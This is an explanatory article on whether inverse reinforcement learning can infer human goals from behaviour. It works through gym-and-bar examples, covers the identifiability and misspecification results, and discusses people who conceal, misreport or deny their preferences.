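# Can inverse reinforcement learning recover human goals when people conceal, misreport or deny them?

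## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer goals from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a goal as numerical rewards, and the system searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the rewards behind it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms for it. Economists have long estimated preferences from choices over time in much the same way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures and shows that the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations.

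IRL has done well where people have no reason to hide what they want, such as when they choose a route. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But people sometimes hide a taste for alcohol, a political opinion or a plan to change jobs. Whether IRL can still find the goal in such cases depends on how the inference works.

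### From goals to behaviour

IRL researchers usually describe a person's situation as a Markov decision process, a simple model of choice over time. Suppose someone spends each evening at either the gym or the bar. The state is whatever about the situation matters for the choice, here being at home with a free evening. The actions are setting out for the gym and setting out for the bar. Transitions are the probabilities of what happens next. Setting out for the gym nearly always leads to the gym, but occasionally the bus breaks down. The reward function represents the person's goals by giving each state or action a number for how much the person values it. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the person picks an action in each state, such as "gym every evening". The person being observed is the demonstrator, and the system that observes them is the learner.

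People's choices take the future into account, so each action needs a score that includes its consequences. That score, Q(s, a), is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the rewards that follow if the person chooses as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. In the gym-and-bar case, tonight's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options, so the two actions differ only in tonight's reward and the calculation is short. If a night at the bar spoiled the next day's training, the learner would have to plan through the consequences under every candidate reward function, and this repeated planning is why IRL requires so much computation.

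Russell originally defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats this definition. Ng and Russell formulated the problem using a Markov decision process. The learner knows the states, actions and transitions, observes optimal behaviour, and has to infer the reward function. They considered both the case where the learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy and the more realistic case where it has only a finite set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

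In both cases they encountered what they called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. If a person goes to the gym every evening, any reward function that values the gym at least as highly as the bar will explain it. So will a reward function that gives zero to everything, because every action is then optimal. The learner therefore can't identify the person's reward function from behaviour alone and needs another principle for choosing among those that fit. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) summarises a survey by Arora and Doshi, which sorts the methods into maximum margin, Bayesian, maximum entropy, and a remaining group that trains a model to predict the behaviour directly.

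### Maximum margin

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. The learner considers only reward functions that make the observed action at least as good as any other in every state. For each state, it calculates the gap in value between the observed action and the next-best one. It then picks the reward function with the largest total gap, after subtracting a penalty on large rewards that favours simple explanations. This is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. If rewards are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and a person goes to the gym every evening, the method assigns 1 to the gym and 0 to the bar. It rejects a reward of zero everywhere because the gaps would total zero.

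Margin methods have trouble with lapses. Suppose the person goes to the bar instead of the gym one evening in ten. A perfectly rational person mixes two options only if they are worth the same, so this policy is optimal only under rewards that value the gym and the bar equally, which leaves no margin to maximise. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) raised this objection to a later margin method by Ratliff and colleagues in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that often no single reward function makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the model leaves out something the demonstrator cares about.

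### Boltzmann rationality and Bayesian inference

Probabilistic methods replace the perfect chooser with someone who usually picks the better option. The most common version is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ available in state s, and R is the reward function. The rationality parameter β measures how consistently the person picks the best action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. Adding the same amount to every action's Q-value doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between Q-values matter.

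The formula can be interpreted in more than one way. Ramachandran and Amir treat a departure from the best action as an error, and β as the learner's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always chooses optimally, and the choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that influenced them, such as a sore knee or a friend's birthday. The two interpretations give identical probabilities for a one-evening choice, so the learner cannot use the formula to determine whether a person who usually trains but is at the bar tonight is making a mistake or has a good reason.

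Ramachandran and Amir combined this model of choice with Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before it has observed anything. For each candidate it works out the Q-values and, from them, the probability of each action that it observed. It multiplies these probabilities together, and Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the observations:

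P(R | observations) = P(observations | R) · P(R) / P(observations)

Take two types of person. One wants to train, so that the gym is worth 1 and the bar 0. The other wants to drink, and the values are the other way round. Let β be 2 and the prior one half. The learner sees one visit to the gym:

P(gym | wants to train) = e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88

P(gym | wants to drink) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²) = 1 / 8.39 = 0.12

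P(wants to train | gym) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

The first and last figures are equal only because the prior is even and the two types mirror each other. Each gym visit multiplies the odds on "wants to train" by e², or about 7.4, so three visits multiply them by e⁶, or about 403, and bring the probability to 0.998. A visit to the bar divides the odds by the same factor, so two evenings at the gym and one at the bar leave the probability at 0.88.

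How fast the learner becomes certain depends heavily on β, which somebody has to assume or estimate:

| Rationality parameter β | Probability of "wants to train" after one gym visit | After three gym visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.993 | above 0.999 |

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on these questions as Russell's doctoral student, described this trade-off in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018). A learner that assumes a person is more rational learns more from each action and can help sooner. If it assumes too much rationality, it can behave quite badly, so he suggested leaning towards underestimating it. In the table, a person whose true β is 0.5 ends up in the less-preferred place on 38 per cent of evenings. One gym visit therefore justifies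 a probability of 0.62 that the person prefers the gym, but a learner that assumes β = 5 assigns it 0.993.

The prior also affects the inference, but its influence fades as the learner observes more behaviour. If the learner starts with a probability of 0.1 that a person wants to train, that probability would rise to 0.45 after one gym visit and 0.98 after three.

Realistic problems have far more than two candidate reward functions, since every state can take any reward within a range. Calculating the posterior exactly is then impractical, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the space of reward functions. At each step it proposes a small change and accepts or rejects it according to how probable the new reward function is relative to the old one, so it spends most of its time among probable reward functions. They also proved that, to act well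 on the demonstrator's behalf, a learner should act on the average reward under the posterior. After one gym visit in the example, that average is 0.88 for the gym and 0.12 for the bar.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated imperfect demonstrator. Bayesian IRL came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The researchers could measure this because they had set the rewards themselves, which is impossible with a human demonstrator. The paper also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of Bayesian IRL. It returns the single most probable reward function when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known and the prior favours rewards near zero, so its margin principle implicitly assumes something about what people's goals are like.

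### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues started from whole courses of action instead of single choices. They describe each path by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and take the reward of a path to be a weighted sum of those features. The learner averages the features over the demonstrator's recorded paths and then looks for a probability distribution over all possible paths with the same averages. Many distributions qualify. The principle of maximum entropy picks the one that is least committed to anything beyond the match, and it has the form

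P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

where f(path) lists the features of the path, θ lists the weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and those with higher reward are exponentially more likely. To find the weights, the learner guesses some, works out which features a person with those weights would accumulate, and compares the result with the data. It raises the weight of any feature that the data contain more of than it predicted, lowers the others, and repeats until the two agree. The weights it ends with are also the ones that make the recorded paths most probable.

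In the gym-and-bar case, the only feature is where the person spends the evening. If they are at the gym on 88 per cent of evenings, the matching weight on the gym relative to the bar is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. This is the reward difference of 1 from the earlier example multiplied by the rationality parameter of 2, and the data determine only the product, not the two factors. If the person was at the gym every recorded evening, no finite weight matches the data exactly, and the learner needs a penalty on large weights to keep the weight from growing without limit.

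The maximum entropy model also gives equally good routes equal probability, whereas applying the Boltzmann formula separately at each fork may not. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch. A driver who chooses at random at each fork takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Under the maximum entropy model, each route has a probability of one third.

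They tested the method on GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles on a road network of over 300,000 segments. In 53 per cent of the 7,403 trips held back from training, the predicted route matched at least 90 per cent of the driver's actual route. The figure was 50 per cent for the action-by-action model, 47 per cent for a maximum-margin method, and 43 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. The method therefore predicted routes modestly better than the alternatives, but the test could not show whether it had found the drivers' actual preferences, because nobody knew what those were.

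A system can predict or imitate behaviour successfully without learning the right reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is enough for a system that drives a taxi through the same streets as the expert.

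### Why use it to learn human values?

Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell gave two motives for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. The first was scientific: reinforcement learning might describe how humans and animals learn, and if so, researchers would want to know what they are rewarded for. The second was to build agents that behave well in a particular domain, using the reward function as a compact description of the task. Inferring that function helps because nobody knows how to write it down for ordinary jobs, such as Rawat and Rust's examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg.

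The difficulty is greater for human values, and mistakes do more harm. Hadfield-Menell argued in the Future of Life Institute interview that the mathematics of artificial intelligence had taken the objective as given, which had "put blinders on the field". Any objective that a designer writes by hand is likely only to correlate with what people want, and a powerful system that optimises it may produce results far from what they want. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), he, Russell and colleagues therefore proposed a robot that shares the human's reward but does not initially know what it is and has to learn it from the human.

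Data on behaviour are also plentiful. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers writing for the AI Alignment Forum, point out that almost any record of human action could be used, from social-media logs and online videos to history books. They name Russell as the most notable advocate of using IRL to learn human values, and many people share the intuition that actions reveal what people want more reliably than words do. Steinhardt and Evans think the approach is promising but also list its pitfalls. The central one is that values never appear in the data, so a learner can check its prediction of what someone will do next but not its explanation of why. Unlike in the taxi example, the explanation matters here because a system that acts on people's behalf in situations they have never faced has no behaviour to copy.

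### What the learner has to assume

Every calculation so far has relied on a behavioural model, the learner's assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. In the gym-and-bar example, the model has five parts.

- Near-rational choice. The demonstrator picks better options more often, and departures are random. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to write a paper, cares about finishing it, and puts it off until the last day. A rational person would start at once or never. After six days the learner, which assumed rationality plus random noise, was very confident that the paper mattered less to Alice than the effort of writing it.

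- Correct beliefs. The demonstrator knows what the actions lead to. Steinhardt and Evans give the case of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes full knowledge concludes that the person wanted a walk.

- Known options. The learner knows what the demonstrator could have done. If the gym shuts for repairs and the learner does not know it, three evenings at the bar cancel three earlier evenings at the gym and take the probability of "wants to train" from 0.998 back to one half, though the person's wishes have not changed.

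- Stable goals. Ramachandran and Amir assume a policy that stays the same over time and does not respond to what happened earlier. That is what entitles the learner to multiply the evidence from separate evenings. Someone who trains for ten evenings in January, loses interest, and drinks for ten in February leaves it exactly where it began, at one half.

- Actions not chosen to influence the learner. The demonstrator goes to the gym for the sake of the gym, and would go just the same if nobody were recording it. As *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* puts the contrast, classical IRL assumes a human who acts optimally in isolation.

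The first four assumptions can fail even when a person has nothing to hide. These failures are cases of misspecification, a mismatch between the behavioural model and how the person really chooses, and a better model of forgetting, procrastination or closing times would in principle repair them. The last assumption is different because, once it fails, the person's behaviour depends on the learner. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues deliberately dropped it to model a cooperative human, who knows that the robot is learning and may choose actions that teach it. Hadfield-Menell reports that modelling this can make learning much faster. A person who can choose actions to teach the robot can also use them to mislead it.

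### Concealment, misreporting and denial

People keep their goals out of sight in several ways, and each does something different to the inference.

Concealment means choosing actions partly to keep an observer from learning one's goals. Suppose a parent in a custody dispute would rather spend the evenings drinking, but goes to the gym three evenings in a row because they expect the other side to obtain their phone's location records. A learner using the standard model wrongly assigns a probability of 0.998 to "wants to train". The probability is so high because the learner treats the visits as three independent pieces of evidence about what the parent enjoys, when the parent made all three because of the phone records. More such visits would make the learner more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

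Misreporting is giving a false answer, rating or comparison about one's preferences. For example, a user who prefers drinking to training may tap "train" when a fitness app asks each Sunday which they would rather do, but still spend their evenings at the bar. The false answer doesn't affect a learner that relies on behaviour alone, but one that learns from ratings or comparisons treats it as data. Misreporting usually takes less time than concealment, since the user can tap a false answer in a second but would have to spend the whole evening away from the bar to hide the preference.

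A person in denial hides a motive from themselves, so neither their words nor their deliberate choices acknowledge it. For example, someone buys a year's gym membership, packs a kit bag every morning and sincerely tells friends that training comes first. On most evenings, though, something comes up, such as a colleague needing company, and they go to the bar again. They are not trying to influence an observer, and asking more carefully or promising secrecy would not help, because they have no truer answer to give. Their evenings suggest that they want to drink, while the membership, the bag and their words suggest that they want to train. Under the standard model, three evenings at the bar give a probability of 0.998 that the person wants to drink. Adding the membership and the bag to the data lowers that probability by an amount that depends on whether the learner treats the bar visits as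 what the person wants or as lapses from it.

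## How accurate must the assumed link between goals and behaviour be?

Suppose a person hides nothing, wants the same things every day, and chooses exactly as the learner's behavioural model describes. Even unlimited observation of this person would not single out one reward function, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a degeneracy that Ng and Russell encountered. Researchers call this the identifiability problem, and Rawat and Rust list it among the basic difficulties that economists and machine-learning researchers still share. The problem is mostly harmless when the person is honest and the model fits, but it becomes serious when the environment changes or the model is slightly wrong.

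### Different rewards, same behaviour

Behaviour cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, because the constant raises the value of every course of action equally. Rescaling is nearly as hard to detect. Doubling every reward leaves a perfectly rational person's choices unchanged, and a Boltzmann-rational person's choices reveal only the product of reward and β, so larger rewards cannot be distinguished from a larger β. Unlike perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality rules out a reward of zero everywhere for anyone who shows a preference, since a person with that reward would spend half their evenings at the gym and half at the bar.

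Potential shaping is less obvious. It moves reward from one moment to another without changing which choices are best. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

R₁ is the original reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A person multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step they have to wait for it. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state.

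Split each evening into two steps, going out and coming home, and let γ be 0.9. An evening at the bar brings a reward of 0 at both steps. Now give the gym a potential of −2 and every other place a potential of 0:

| Reward function | Arriving at the gym | Coming home from the gym | Value of the evening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| Shaped | −0.8 | 2 | −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1 |

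The original reward describes someone who enjoys the gym, while the shaped one describes someone who dislikes the gym and loves leaving it. Both people value a gym evening at 1 and a bar evening at 0, so they behave identically. Shaping with any potential preserves behaviour in this way, because it subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action available in state s and so leaves the differences between those values unchanged.

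Chance events create a further ambiguity. Suppose the bus to the gym breaks down one evening in ten. A reward of 1 for reaching the gym and 0 for a breakdown averages 0.9. So does a reward of −1 for reaching the gym and 18 for a breakdown, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18 = 0.9. The person decides before knowing whether the bus will break down, so only the average affects the choice. Skalse and Abate call changing the rewards in a way that preserves this average S′-redistribution.

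Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, their behaviour determines their reward function up to shaping and redistribution. Neither changes the ranking, so a learner with the right model always ends up with a reward function that ranks policies as the person would. For example, if the person's goals favour going to the gym, an app that books their evenings will choose the gym under any of the equivalent reward functions. The remaining ambiguity matters only to someone who wants to know whether the person enjoys training.

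### Moving to a new environment

If the bus company repairs its buses, the two rewards in the breakdown example no longer lead to the same choice. Setting out for the gym is now worth 1 under the first and −1 under the second, so a system that had learned the second would send the person to the bar. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem for the shaped reward in the table. At γ = 0.3, a gym evening is still worth 1 under the original reward, but −0.8 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.2 under the shaped one.

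Skalse and Abate proved that this is a general limit. Once the transitions or the discount factor change, none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee that the learned reward still leads to the right policy, even if the model describes the person perfectly. Hardly anyone would believe in a reward of 18 for a broken-down bus, and a sensible prior would reject it, but that conclusion would come from the prior rather than the observed behaviour.

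Observing the person in more than one environment can resolve the ambiguity. If the learner watches the same person before and after the repairs, it has two equations for two unknown rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Its learner cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. The error across those environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and in the paper's experiments the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. If a new environment depends on some part of the reward that none of the observed ones revealed, an error remains however long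 the learner watches. The method is also better suited to robotics laboratories, where the friction of a surface is easy to change, than to the study of people's lives.

An observer who knows an agent's goal can still fail to predict its behaviour in a new environment, because the agent's beliefs are hidden. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows which outcome the system is trying to achieve, and the system has correctly learned how each treatment works for its current patients. Then it meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper constructs two sets of beliefs that match everything the observer has seen. Under one, the first treatment works for 20 per cent of the new patients and the second for 80 per cent. Under the other,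 the figures are 80 and 40 per cent, so the system would make the opposite choice. The paper also derives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision, which is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old environment.

### What it means for a model to be robust

Real people don't fit any of the standard models exactly, so the practical question is how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate's framework makes this precise. Let f be the learner's behavioural model, a rule that turns each reward function into a policy, and let g be the rule that the person really follows. A person with the true reward function R* behaves according to g(R*). The learner, after unlimited data, settles on a reward function R′ that would produce the same behaviour under its own model:

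f(R′) = g(R*)

For the model f to be robust to g, R′ must be close enough to R* for every possible R*. The model f must also give an acceptable answer when it is correct, and g must never produce behaviour that is impossible under f.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether a learned reward is close enough to the true one. The weaker standard requires both rewards to have the same optimal policies, which is sufficient if the system can find an optimal policy. The stricter standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, which matters in complicated environments where the system may have to use a policy that isn't optimal.

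They applied both standards to the three usual models: perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Maximum causal entropy, a later variant of the maximum entropy method, describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. A parameter α sets the size of the bonus.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if only the optimal policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
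| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, provided the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong α |

The perfectly rational model fails the stricter standard even when it is correct, because someone who always goes to the gym, for example, never shows which option they like second best.

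Under the weaker standard, the person need not follow the Boltzmann model's exponential formula at all. They could go to the gym on 60 or 99 per cent of evenings, for any reason, and the learner would still correctly conclude that the gym is best. The stricter standard is much harder to meet. Someone might like the gym best, the bar second and the cinema least, but go to the cinema more often than the bar because the cinema is next door. If the learner's model ignores distance, it will rank the gym first but reverse the other two, and it will recommend the cinema when the gym closes.

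Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the Boltzmann model as robust to at least moderate misspecification. For human goals, a lot depends on whether the person takes the best action more often than any other. Someone who is merely careless meets this condition, but someone who keeps putting off what matters to them, or who goes to the gym to conceal a taste for drinking, does not.

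A wrong β is harmless under both standards because it only rescales the reward. If a person's true β is 0.5 and the gym is worth 1 more than the bar, they go to the gym on 62 per cent of evenings. A learner that assumes β = 5 infers a difference of only 0.1 from the same frequency, but still ranks the gym above the bar. This is consistent with Hadfield-Menell's warning about assuming too much rationality, which concerns a learner that has seen only a few choices. The result applies only to one person at a time, because a system that added up several people's learned rewards would give too little weight to those whose choices were noisier than it assumed.

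### Small errors in discounting and dynamics

In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, but only when an exact match is required. They thought a nearly correct discount factor would presumably produce a reward that ranks policies in a similar order, and they left that case for later.

Two years later, Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) replaced the yes-or-no standard with a distance between reward functions. To calculate it, they remove the effects of potential shaping and redistribution from each function and scale the result to a standard length. The distance runs from 0, when the two functions rank policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong,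 no model that is unaffected by potential shaping can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. The same is true of models unaffected by redistribution when the assumed transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Both results apply to all three standard models, because neither potential shaping nor redistribution affects the behaviour they predict.

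The gym example shows how this can happen. Suppose the person really enjoys the gym, with a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for coming home, and has a discount factor of 0.89. The learner assumes 0.90. Many reward functions fit the person's behaviour under that assumption, including one that gives −179 for arriving at the gym and 200 for coming home:

At γ = 0.90: −179 + 0.90 × 200 = 1

At γ = 0.89: −179 + 0.89 × 200 = −1

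This reward explains the behaviour perfectly under the learner's discount factor, but under the person's own it makes the bar the better choice. An error of 0.01 reverses the preference because shaping can add huge rewards that cancel only at exactly the assumed discount factor. Nobody knows people's discount factors nearly that precisely, and Skalse and Abate note that published estimates cover a fairly wide range.

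They also considered behaviour that differs slightly from what the model predicts. A model is robust to such differences only if very different goals always lead to clearly different behaviour. Neither the Boltzmann model nor maximum causal entropy has this property. With β at 2, a person who values the gym 0.001 more than the bar goes there on 50.05 per cent of evenings, and one who values it 0.001 less goes on 49.95 per cent. The two people rank the gym and the bar in opposite orders, but a slight disturbance or ordinary sampling error would make the learner mistake one person for the other.

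The example of the misjudged discount factor is more worrying, because that person loses their evenings at the gym. The nearly indifferent person loses almost nothing if the learner gets their preference wrong. This is still the worst possible error by Skalse and Abate's distance, because that measure disregards the size of the rewards.

Both results are also worst-case. A model counts as not robust if there is a single pair of reward functions that the learner might confuse, even if it would do well on nearly all others. A learner that prefers small, simple rewards would never choose −179 and 200 when 1 and 0 fit equally well. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards in this way could avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the person's true reward must be among those that remain. That is easier to ensure for route choice than for human values in general.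 They show that accurate inference isn't guaranteed, but don't estimate how often it fails.

### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they first show a negative result. Where actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does, for any set of recorded actions there could be a person who differs from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount and yet leads the learner to a badly wrong reward. They construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the recorded actions and almost nothing else, and they consider such a person very unlikely to exist.

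Their main result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for an option rises, a person who has come to prefer it never switches back. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't change their mind because chocolate has become even better. Under this assumption, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour)

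The constant c measures how strongly the assumption holds. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If researchers halve the divergence by improving their model of human behaviour, the bound on the error also halves.

For example, suppose the gym is worth 2 more than the bar. The learner assumes β = 1 and so expects gym visits on 88 per cent of evenings, but the person goes on only 80 per cent. The divergence is 0.027. If the learner considers only differences between −2 and 2, c is about 0.077, and the bound on the squared error is about 0.7. With plenty of data, the learner would infer a difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The squared error is then 0.38, which is within the bound.

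The example also shows why the two groups disagree. Hong and colleagues count the gap between 2 and 1.39 as an error, but by Skalse and Abate's measure there is no error, since the gym still comes first. Skalse and Abate object that the numerical distance between two rewards is a poor guide to whether acting on one would satisfy the other. For example, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close together but lead to opposite choices.

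A more important difference is that Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the person's behaviour best. This assumption is meant to keep identifiability separate from misspecification, but it also excludes the shaped alternatives that make a tiny discounting error so damaging in Skalse and Abate's proof. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A better model of the person gives a better inferred reward if something other than behaviour has already narrowed the candidates to one per pattern of behaviour, but it may not otherwise.

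Log-concavity can also fail, as it does in a simple navigation problem given by Hong and colleagues. Still, their experiments favour the optimistic view. In small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, models that were slightly wrong about simulated biases produced only small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true of a bias derived from real people's play. Players agree on the goal of landing a spacecraft and have no reason to hide it, so these results are evidence about clumsiness and short-sightedness more than about contested or embarrassing motives.

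Villin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task, or more or less random than the learner assumes. They require that some reward function close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment observed. The learned reward then carries over to other environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. Part of the error shrinks with more data. The rest is proportional to how far the person falls short of their own goals, and no number of demonstrations removes it. A wrong noise level meets the requirement because it amounts to multiplying the true reward by a constant. The requirement fails when a person acts as if they wanted something quite different, because the reward that explains their behaviour is then far from the true one.

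### Alice's nine days

Procrastination is an ordinary behaviour that the standard models get badly wrong. In the simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice puts off writing a paper until the last of nine days. Working subtracts 1 for effort and earns her a reward R for the finished paper, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The learner has to infer R.

If choices are partly random, someone who cared about the paper might wait a day or two, but each further day of waiting makes it look more likely that Alice doesn't care. Suppose, for simplicity, that β is 2 and the paper is worth either 3 or 0 to her. If it is worth 3, working today and working tomorrow have almost the same value, so she waits about half the time. If it is worth 0, waiting is worth 0 and working −1, so she waits 88 per cent of the time. Each day of waiting therefore multiplies the odds that she doesn't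 care by 0.88/0.5, or 1.76. Six days multiply them by about 30, which raises the learner's probability that she doesn't care to 97 per cent if it started at 50 per cent.

Steinhardt and Evans's learner was also very confident after six days, but it had to estimate both R and how noisy Alice's choices were. When she wrote the paper on the ninth day, the learner inferred that her choices had been very noisy all along. Its estimate of R fell back to just above its starting value, so it had learned almost nothing from the nine days of data about how much she cared.

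The researchers ran the same data through a second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to put extra weight on the immediate present. If Alice counts tomorrow's effort at half of today's, postponing the work seems to save her 0.5 for a tiny penalty. The same calculation applies each morning until the deadline, when she can no longer postpone. The second model never assigned a high probability to the possibility that she didn't care. It succeeded because the researchers had included the right bias among its options, which they could do because they had created Alice.

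Better prediction might not have exposed the first model's mistake. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few details of the plan wrong could easily score lower, so selecting models by accuracy may favour the wrong account of what the person wants.

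### When no reward fits

In Alice's case, a wrong model could still produce some explanation for the behaviour. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues looked for a case where it couldn't in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025). They simulated a driver with limited attention, who plans a route using only the objects they notice and tends to overlook ice. The car slips sideways on ice with a probability of 0.4, and may then hit a traffic cone or a parked car.

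From 100 simulated drives, they fitted a standard IRL model, which assumes that the driver sees everything. To make the task easier, they gave the model the true rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions. They fitted the level of noise, the discount factor, and an extra reward for driving on ice between cones, in case the driver enjoyed it. The model still couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The simulated driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted model visited mainly the first and drove so erratically that it sometimes failed to reach the goal. The simulated driver had no wish to cross the ice, and adding such a wish to the model didn't make up for leaving out the driver's inattention.

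Banerjee and colleagues then inferred the driver's biases directly. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, they recovered the tendencies to notice or ignore ice and cones fairly accurately. The tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to recover, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers notice them whatever their habits. The method also worked in ten traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings of real roads, using about twelve minutes of driving per simulated driver. However, every experiment used simulated drivers, and the researchers supplied the rewards and the list of possible biases. They leave inferring goals and biases together to future work, and a no-free-lunch theorem shows that this is impossible if the learner has only the behaviour and a preference for simple explanations.

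## Can the learner discover how a person departs from rationality?

A learner with a wrong behavioural model cannot find the right one from behaviour alone, however much it sees. Mindermann and Armstrong proved this in 2018 in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. To work out both what someone wants and how they tend to go wrong, as people seem to do with their friends, the learner also needs assumptions about people. The methods that have had some success differ mainly in which assumptions they use.

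### One habit, three explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong divide a person into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. Boltzmann rationality is one planner, and a procrastinator has another. The learner sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

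Suppose someone goes to the gym every evening. At least three pairs fit:

| Person | What they want | How they choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | To train | Always takes the best option |
| Anti-rational | To drink | Always takes the worst option |
| Creature of habit | Nothing | Goes to the gym regardless of what they want |

Each of these people would go to the gym every evening. If the learner starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third, those probabilities will be the same after a thousand visits.

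Noisy choices do not help the learner either. Under the Boltzmann formula, a person with β = 2 who values the gym 1 unit more than the bar chooses the gym on 88 per cent of evenings, and so does a person with β = −2 who values the bar 1 unit more than the gym. Standard methods exclude the second person because they restrict β to positive values.

No behaviour can rule out any reward function. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives, so the planner and the reward function together produce the policy.

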